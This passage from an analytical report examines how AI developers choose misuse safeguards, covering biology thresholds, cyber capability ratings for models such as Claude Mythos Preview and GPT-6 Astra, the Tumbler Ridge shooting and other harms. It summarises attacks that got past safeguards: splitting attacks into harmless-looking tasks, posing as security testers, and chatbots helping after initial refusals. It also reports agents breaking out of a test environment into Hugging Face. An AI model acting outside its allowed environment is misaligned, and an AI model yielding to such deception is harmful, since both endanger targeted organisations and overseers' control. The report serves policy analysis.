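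The other reading is that a few specialists made the original judgement and the companies passed it on. The companies used the same evaluators, Gryphon from the beginning and SecureBio later. They helped pay for the same tests, met in the same working group and read one another's policies. Each new framework that mentioned novices and biological weapons made the subject look better established to the next company.

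Companies seem to have chosen biology before they had formal ways to coordinate, but on the advice of some of the same experts. Since 2024, they have deliberately made their thresholds and tests more alike. Their six matching policies are therefore stronger evidence than one opinion, but much weaker evidence than six independent opinions.

The case for independent confirmation would be much stronger if internal documents from 2022 and 2023 showed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had ranked biology first before they consulted Gryphon, RAND or Anthropic. Outsiders could also give separate panels the same evidence on biology, cyber, fraud and manipulation, and have each panel rank the dangers before it saw any company's framework. The panels would include specialists in all four fields.

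A serious flaw in a shared test would also help show whether developers had reached the same conclusion independently. Suppose researchers found that scores on the virology test did not predict how much a model helps with practical laboratory work. A developer with its own evidence could explain why it was keeping its safeguards, while one that had relied on the test would have to find new evidence or reconsider. If every developer kept the same safeguards and none could give a separate reason, they had probably agreed originally because they copied one another.

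## Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and the rise of cyber safeguards in 2026

Anthropic found an AI-assisted cyberattack under way on its own platform, whereas developers and their shared advisers had to reason about AI-assisted biological attacks without a known example.

### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic's investigators noticed a group using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The investigators confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

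The attackers chose the targets. Their software then divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave these to copies of Claude without revealing the overall purpose. The attackers also told Claude they worked for security firms and were doing defensive tests. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic estimated that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting a network to breaking into it.

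Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers down. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so they had to check its results. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, so the attack was new mainly in its automation. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human involvement. That claim rests on Anthropic's own investigation, and the company can see only what people do with Claude.

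Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations, improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect such attacks earlier. These measures strengthened its monitoring, but Anthropic's 2026 policy still has no capability threshold for cyber misuse.

### OpenAI's first High rating

On 23 January 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would soon reach the High level for cybersecurity, according to HackerNoob.tips (2026), a security blog. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, and, as a precaution, treated it as High in the system card. OpenAI had taken the same precaution for biology with ChatGPT agent less than seven months earlier.

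Outside measurements also showed that cyber capabilities were improving quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, and the leading models of the spring substantially exceeded even that rate. The institute could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a one-time jump.

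### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, reported that the model had already found thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic feared that other developers' models would soon be able to do the same, and that some of those developers would be less careful. It therefore gave the model to a group of companies, including Amazon Web Services, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them.

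The AI newsletter *The Batch* noted in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* that the 244-page model card for Claude Mythos Preview was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic explained that it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to test them on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk.

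Governments wanted someone independent to check the company's claims, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The AI Security Institute was well placed to do this because it had tested models on cyber tasks since 2023. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on short exercises in which a model hunts for a hidden piece of text, and significant improvement on long simulated attacks. One such attack, "The Last Ones", simulates the takeover of a company's network in 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

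A month later the institute tested a newer version, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, two equally good models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, so the doubling is only weak evidence of progress. Stronger evidence is that the newer version also completed another simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had completed before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

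These simulations do not show what would happen on a hardened network, one whose owners have added strong protections. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* concluded from the institute's first tests that Mythos Preview could not reliably attack such networks autonomously.

Anthropic's own testing prompted the restriction. The institute published its results after Anthropic had announced the restriction, and they confirmed the company's judgement.

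The restriction on models of this class lasted nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards against hacking and against sensitive questions in biology, and gave a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to partners who already had Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. The safeguards may have improved that fast, or the first restriction may have been stricter than necessary. In its September misuse report, Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. This is mildly reassuring, although attackers may have chosen models easier to misuse.

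### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. It compared the situation with June 2025, when OpenAI's models were approaching the High level in biology. OpenAI's framework requires it to protect a Critical model during development as well as after release, so the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)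 suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. The evidence included a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected Astra had learned about some of those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 severe flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws nobody had known about.

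The most direct evidence came from laboratory attacks on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and supervised it without advising it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Astra also went from an ordinary user's access to full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

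Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently, reported less conclusive results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

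OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, while its own experts describe success against one browser and one operating system. On a strict reading, that may not be enough. OpenAI had some reason to choose the higher rating when in doubt, because underrating such a model would be worse than giving it unnecessary safeguards. The rating also advertises the model's ability, but it obliged OpenAI to delay the product and restrict what customers could do with it.

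OpenAI treats Astra as High rather than Critical in biology, and the model scored below the threshold on all four of the company's current tests for Critical. Anthropic likewise judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. Cyber is therefore the only kind of misuse for which either company has announced that a model reached that company's highest level.

The biological tests are much weaker evidence of how far away that level is than the cyber tests, where an attack on a browser either works or fails. They ask a model to predict the results of unpublished experiments, for example how a change to a human protein affects its function. OpenAI admits that it is hard to decide which score would be dangerous, and it set provisional thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In the closest case, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of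 0.600.

### Misuse and the laboratories' own agents

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that other models had also worked outside their test environments. No user asked for these actions, so they were failures of alignment and containment rather than misuse.

OpenAI's safeguards for Astra address both misuse by people and unauthorized actions by the model itself, so it is easy to overestimate how much of the new work concerns misuse. A new monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions to detect when the model exceeds its instructions, but this would do little to stop a criminal whose instructions the model follows. Other measures help with both problems. For example, encrypting the model's weights protects them from thieves and from a model trying to copy itself.

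### Safeguards that depend on who is asking

Attackers and defenders need much of the same help. A company that finds a flaw in its software, for example, often has to write a working attack to learn whether the flaw matters. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore block most advanced cyber requests in their public models and lift some blocks for verified users.

OpenAI runs its Trusted Access for Cyber programme under the name Daybreak. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would have access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first. OpenAI planned to extend access through a tier called Daybreak Blue, which requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

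Access to Daybreak Blue raised Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% for requests to write an attack that proves a flaw is real, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for simulated attacks of the kind companies commission to test their defences. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work, much of which OpenAI considers outside the programme's purpose.

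Verification makes the espionage group's cover story harder to use. In 2025 the attackers could tell Claude that they were security professionals, and Claude had no way to check. An access programme checks such claims before the conversation begins. But someone can steal a verified account, and account theft is already common in ordinary cybercrime. In one group of cases from Anthropic's September report, an attacker used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

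Attacks split into harmless-looking tasks also remain a problem. OpenAI says it assesses cyber risk across whole operations because a user can combine permitted steps from different sessions, accounts and products. It monitors more of the history of accounts it considers high-risk and makes the model refuse most of their dual-use requests. In biology, the company worries less about a single answer getting past its safeguards because it expects an attacker to need repeated help. In cyber, it also tracks individual failures that would enable one important step, because a single working attack can be reused against many victims.

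Anthropic announced its expanded counterpart, the Cyber Verification Program, on 6 October. An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which cover its most capable models, including Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Verified professionals get weaker blocking, and the organisations in Project Glasswing move to the Specialized Access tier. An unofficial guide to the models, Mythos' *Project Glasswing*, puts their number at about 200 organisations in June, up from about 50 at the launch.

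These safeguards also hinder defenders. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits on Astra would stop some companies and agencies from repairing weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A large software company can apply for access and wait, but a small hospital with one computer technician probably won't, even though criminals attack hospitals too.

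OpenAI also said in September that it was working with other companies on a common way to rate jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum later published such a framework for cyber threats, so developers were now coordinating on cyber misuse as they already had on biology.

### What triggered the safeguards

Developers first protected both fields because they could not rule out danger, but what they knew at the time was quite different.

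| | Biology, 2025 | Cyber, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from tests | Better scores on written questions; better plans for acquiring a weapon | Completed attacks on simulated networks and real products |
| Misuse already seen | No publicly known attack with a model's help | Intrusions, data theft and extortion |
| How the uncertainty developed | OpenAI still called High a precaution for Astra in September 2026 | OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a finding of Critical in 25 days |
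| Worst case the developers feared | An epidemic that kills millions | Disabled infrastructure, or an attack on finance that costs billions |

Measured capability best explains the timing of the cyber safeguards. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent no extra cyber protection in 2025, then raised the cyber rating for its models twice in seven months as later models did better. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview after the model found flaws in software that most of the world uses, although no threshold required this. Anthropic's most restrictive release so far was outside the formal part of its safety framework, so counting thresholds can miss an important safeguard.

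Cyber safeguards became stricter once models could plausibly do damage on a very large scale, as we would expect if developers ranked dangers by expected harm. That damage is still a projection. OpenAI's scenarios include an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, and no known misuse case comes close to that.

Easier testing may also have helped cyber overtake biology. OpenAI settled its doubts about Astra in under four weeks because it could watch the model break into real products. It would have no comparably quick test for a future model that was equally dangerous in biology. The lack of a Critical rating in biology may therefore be partly due to the limits of the available tests rather than a smaller danger.

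Real incidents influenced the strictest safeguards less than one might expect. After the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic improved its monitoring but left its best models on general sale. It also updated its classifiers and probes after studying the 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse. Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now stood out by how well they organised AI agents to work together, rather than by technical skill.

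The misuse that Anthropic has seen also differs from what OpenAI's Critical threshold measures. That threshold concerns new flaws and new kinds of attack, whereas the espionage group mostly used known tools. Anthropic wrote in September that AI's ability to develop new attacks was a danger, but that the risk was "more pronounced" across a whole operation, because attackers could work faster on more targets with fewer people. One Russian espionage group used AI to rewrite its malware automatically whenever a security product detected it. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters collective, which steals data and demands payment for it, used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

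All of these operations used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The harm Anthropic could document therefore came through models with lighter cyber safeguards, while the strictest safeguards were on more capable models that the attackers were not using. Anthropic can fairly reply that those attackers might have done much worse with Mythos. But a company guided mainly by incidents would have put its strictest safeguards on the models criminals were already using.

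Commercial interest is harder to dismiss as a motive. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview (Quartz, 2026), and companies that came to depend on it for security could later become paying customers. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also effective publicity. But Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales, and OpenAI delayed its most important product of the year. Commercial interest probably influenced the form of the safeguards more than their timing, since verified access lets a developer restrict a model and still sell it to the security industry.

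Governments had asked for work on both biology and cyber since 2023, and they became alarmed again in April, after Anthropic's announcement. The British institute then tested the model, and Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government. Government pressure seems to have helped keep the safeguards in place after a developer had chosen them.

### Google DeepMind and the return to biology

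By contrast, Google DeepMind added a lower type of threshold to its published framework in April 2026 that covers only CBRN misuse, so its models would trigger a formal response earlier in biology than in cyber.

By September, AI executives and biosecurity experts increasingly believed that biology might be the next field they had to secure after cyber, according to OODA Loop's summary of a press report. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious use of Google DeepMind's models, said that the information needed to make a biological weapon is also useful for making an antidote or a vaccine. A similar problem had led OpenAI and Anthropic to verify security professionals.

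Developers continued to strengthen their biological safeguards while cyber got most of the attention. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic had further restricted potentially dangerous biological research in its latest models. OpenAI tested Astra, without its external filters, on prompts designed to get past the training of earlier models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 98.2% of the prompts in the most severe biological category, compared with 10.3% for Sol. The choice of prompts exaggerates Sol's weakness, but refusal rates rose more in biology than in cyber.

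OpenAI is also preparing for a model that reaches Critical in biology. It brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders for two days to work out what would hold back an expert who wanted to create a new pathogen. It is writing four scenarios to test its safeguards against, but it has not yet decided what those safeguards will be.

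## Violence, fraud and sexual imagery: misuse below the catastrophic thresholds

No attack so far linked to a chatbot comes near OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Developers address smaller crimes through model training, general usage rules and the trust and safety staff who enforce those rules.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

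On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned one of her ChatGPT accounts eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and staff then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, says some employees took the user's descriptions of gun violence as signs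 of possible real violence and wanted to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it.

She kept using ChatGPT after the ban through a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) draws on her chat history and describes repeated conversations between June 2025 and February 2026 about building and using firearms. ChatGPT advised her on a firearm part she was making. It also wrote violent scenarios at her request, and in one of them it estimated how many people an attacker might hit.

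Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack. The government of British Columbia thinks it could have and has sued OpenAI, as Owen (2026) reported on 21 September in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. But police already knew about the shooter's mental health problems, and had removed guns from her home and later returned them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*.

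According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers add that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that her daily use fell from about 30 messages to about three after October 2025. This suggests that staff would have struggled to identify a target, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI was right in June 2025, when some of the people who had read the messages were already worried.

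### Different standards of proof

Within weeks of banning the account, OpenAI turned on biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent as a precaution. But it wanted positive signs of a plan before it called the police about a user.

Much of this difference is defensible. A biological filter's mistake denies someone an answer, while a mistaken referral can send police to a teenager's home. OpenAI cited that risk, along with privacy, ten days after the shooting, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, told The Straits Times that AI companies should not become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies violence prevention at the University of Ottawa, called the decision a missed opportunity but agreed that privacy made such cases difficult.

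OpenAI also had options between banning an account and calling the police. One was a filter on weapons questions, which would have applied to the second account even though nobody at OpenAI knew whose it was. But hunters ask about firearms and novelists ask about murder, so such a filter would block far more legitimate conversations than a filter on questions about nerve agents.

OpenAI has since accepted that burden for its younger users. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that ChatGPT will restrict practical information about weapons for teenagers, even if they show no violent intent. OpenAI is also tightening limits for users of all ages on detailed reconstructions of past attacks. The rule for teenagers resembles a biological filter because it depends on the subject of the question rather than the apparent motive. Van Rootselaar was 18 when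 she attacked the school, so this rule might not have covered her for the whole period.

### Police referrals before and after the shooting

OpenAI used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to Mint. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that rate, it would make at least 800 a year, roughly 25 to 50 times as many as before.

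Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for the figure. Outsiders would need to know how many accounts the company reviewed and how many referrals the police considered justified to interpret it. The increase could mean that OpenAI is catching more people who are dangerous, sending police to more people who are harmless, or both. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and then one every six months.

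Political pressure explains part of the policy change. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun to revise its criteria "several months" before her letter of 26 February, which would be before the shooting. Under the revised criteria, a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer the account, and it would have referred the one it banned in June. OpenAI made other promises only after Canadian ministers summoned it. The ministers met its staff on 24 February and were disappointed to hear of no substantial new measures, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). The Logic reported that the ministers threatened to legislate. Two days after the meeting, OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

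If a court found that AI developers have a duty to warn the police, developers would have a legal threshold for violence that none of their safety frameworks contains. OpenAI has asked a federal judge in California to dismiss 41 lawsuits, arguing that the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations as speech and that the company had no such duty. On 17 December the judge will hear its separate request to move the litigation to British Columbia.

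### The Grok images and the EU ban

In January 2026 people used xAI's chatbot Grok to "undress" women and children in pictures. Owen and Hayes's policy brief for Canadian ministers, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, puts the number of non-consensual sexualised images in the millions.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm counts deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. The Tumbler Ridge shooting falls below the threshold because too few people died. The Grok images also fall below it, but because most of the harm they do is of kinds the definition doesn't count. This is a more serious weakness in the definition, since such abuse would not qualify at any scale.

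A capability threshold would probably not help much, because it is meant to warn a developer that a dangerous ability may be about to arrive, and image models could already make these pictures. A requirement on the safeguard would be more useful, such as a limit on how often a persistent user may get a forbidden image before the developer has to withdraw the feature. Setting that limit would not require comparing the harm of sexual abuse with that of an epidemic.

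The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the European Union's amendments to its AI rules ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The EU's Code of Practice doesn't include sexual imagery among its systemic risks, so lawmakers dealt with it outside the system of frameworks and thresholds. Canada could take a similar route, since Owen and Hayes want its planned online harms law to cover consumer chatbots.

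Grok is a poor example of work on biological risk crowding out work on everyday harms, although critics sometimes cite it alongside Tumbler Ridge as evidence that developers have neglected those harms. In mid-2025, xAI had published nothing on whether it tested its models for biological risk.

### What developers do about other kinds of misuse

The table shows the strongest known measures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take against five other kinds of misuse. Developers publish much less about these subjects than about biology, so a company may have measures even where the entry is "None found".

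| Kind of misuse | Capability threshold | Dedicated classifier | Usage rules with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | None | None found | Anthropic and OpenAI investigate and ban accounts; none found that is specific to fraud at Google DeepMind |
| Influence operations | Google DeepMind, for harmful manipulation; Anthropic, outside its Responsible Scaling Policy | None found | Anthropic and OpenAI investigate and ban accounts |
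| Conventional weapons and explosives | None | None found that blocks answers; OpenAI uses general classifiers to flag accounts for review | OpenAI bans users and refers some to the police; Anthropic relies on training and general monitoring; none found that is specific at Google DeepMind |
| Mass surveillance | None | None found | No dedicated measure found |
| Help for a small group to seize power | None | None found | No dedicated measure found |

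Fraud cases show why companies rely on investigators. Qazinform's *OpenAI outlines steps against misuse of AI tools* describes a network that used AI-written advertisements and chatbots to promote a fake dating service to young men in Indonesia, then moved the conversations to private messages and asked for money. In another scheme, accounts posed as lawyers who could recover fraud victims' losses. Neither the advertisements nor the fake lawyers' letters would have contained much that a filter could detect.

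Investigators also have an advantage against influence operations, where the people behind a text matter more than its content. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts led to a self-described expert community in Israel, which published copied academic work and an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. OpenAI traced the accounts to Russia and banned them. It thought the campaign had reached fairly small audiences, which supports its view that there is time to investigate such operations after they begin.

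Refusal training is the main safeguard against chatbots helping with conventional attacks, and it often fails. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported in November that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, had obtained information for hypothetical attacks from all four chatbots after initial refusals. A test like this shows that the safeguard can fail, but it does not measure how much the answers would add to what an attacker could find elsewhere.

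Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, has counted more than 30 publicly known cases in which people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, with more than 70 deaths, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (2026). Some of these attackers would presumably have killed without a chatbot, so the count doesn't measure how many deaths AI caused. The death toll exceeds the 50-death threshold in OpenAI's 2026 governance document, but that threshold applies to a single incident.

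General rules may cover some cases of mass surveillance and seizures of power. For example, OpenAI's usage policies prohibit intimidation and illicit activity, which would include an illegal coup. But the surveillance may be legal where it happens, and a government that wants to watch its critics may be a paying customer.

### The gaps within CBRN

Coverage is also uneven among the weapons that developers do treat as catastrophic. Biology gets the most tests, and OpenAI relies on those tests for chemistry too. Anthropic's first real-time filters for Claude Opus 4 did not cover chemical weapons. Judging by their titles, none of the Frontier Model Forum's publications deals with chemical or radiological weapons alone.

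Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, get the least attention. Of the three developers, only Google DeepMind still includes them in a threshold, as part of CBRN.

Past attacks don't support such a large gap between biology and chemistry, since the Tokyo sarin attack alone killed more people than the biological attacks counted over half a century. The case for the gap depends on contagion, which is a good reason to make biological safeguards stricter. But contagion doesn't mean that a biological test can detect when a model becomes dangerous in chemistry. Developers could check whether it can by running a modest number of chemical tests.

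### Trust and safety compared with catastrophic-risk safeguards

Developers can answer that people already work on these harms. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who read the conversation around each automated flag and can ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. These staff examine the user's behavior rather than the model's abilities, which are what capability thresholds concern. Models have been able to write fraudulent emails for years, so a developer would learn little from testing each new one for that ability.

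A framework that covers every harm may not protect well against any of them. If dozens of harms could each delay a model's release, staff would have to spread scarce expertise across dozens of tests, and managers would be tempted to set thresholds so high or so vague that none ever took effect. OpenAI's old persuasion scale, with its "country-wide change agent", suggests that this danger is real.

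Work on everyday harms may also improve safeguards against catastrophic misuse. In 2026 OpenAI described a method it had developed for self-harm and violence that helps ChatGPT detect risk building up over time. The company said it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

Critics reply that trust and safety rules are less binding than the catastrophic safeguards. They include no published capability thresholds and no test that a model must pass, and they don't oblige the company to hold back a release after a bad result. The critics are mostly right. OpenAI has published its standard for calling the police, and system cards include general tests of harmful requests, but neither can hold back a release as a High rating can. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 even though the model handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. The company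 may have been right that the difference was too small to justify a delay, but its policy didn't require it to explain why, as it would have for a result in biology.

A written rule also affects who wins an argument inside a company. According to Mint, investigators at OpenAI wanted to refer many more cases in 2025, while its legal team, reportedly echoing Altman's views, argued for more privacy. The investigators could not insist on a referral because the standard left room for judgement. In biology, a worried employee at Anthropic could cite the written rule that uncertainty was enough to activate safeguards.

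Outsiders have trouble checking either side's account. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI was contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents on its policies and on the attacker's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI has also asked the California court to keep the attacker's full chat history sealed, arguing that publication could affect the police investigation. In his *Globe and Mail* column *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argued that Canada should require openness rather than more reports to the police. Publishing rules and error rates would help under either policy, because people could see how many harmless users a stricter standard affects.

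None of the three developers appears to publish staffing figures, which would show how seriously each takes this work. The available enforcement figures aren't comparable either, because OpenAI's 200 referrals concern violence and Anthropic's 832 banned accounts concern cyber misuse.

### Smaller harms and missing definitions

Shootings and attacks with ordinary explosives have no capability threshold mainly because each event is comparatively small. Most of the forecasts put expected deaths from biological attack higher, although a sceptic could cite the lowest ones to disagree. Either way, the ranking justifies at most spending less on preventing violence, not neglecting an improvement as basic as recognising a banned user who comes back.

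The harm from fraud is small per victim but large in total. OpenAI already counts the combined harm of many attacks when it rates a model High in cybersecurity, and it could treat fraud the same way, for example by setting a threshold for models that can run a whole scam against thousands of people without human help. Nobody has published such a threshold, and the small harm from each fraud doesn't explain why.

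The size of the possible harm is an even weaker explanation for how developers treat surveillance and the seizure of power. The damage could last for decades, and the experts in the Delphi study gave the concentration of power more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Developers lack a definition of the dangerous ability in this area. A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and informers, any of whom might refuse. Developers could set a threshold for a model that replaces enough of these people for a small group to carry out a coup alone, much as Anthropic's CB-2 threshold describes a model that replaces rare weapons specialists.

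Testers could estimate how much of that work a model can do. Enforcing the threshold would be harder, because account monitoring depends on the developer being willing and able to ban the person responsible. That person might be a head of government whose agencies run the model on their own computers, or an executive of the company that made it.
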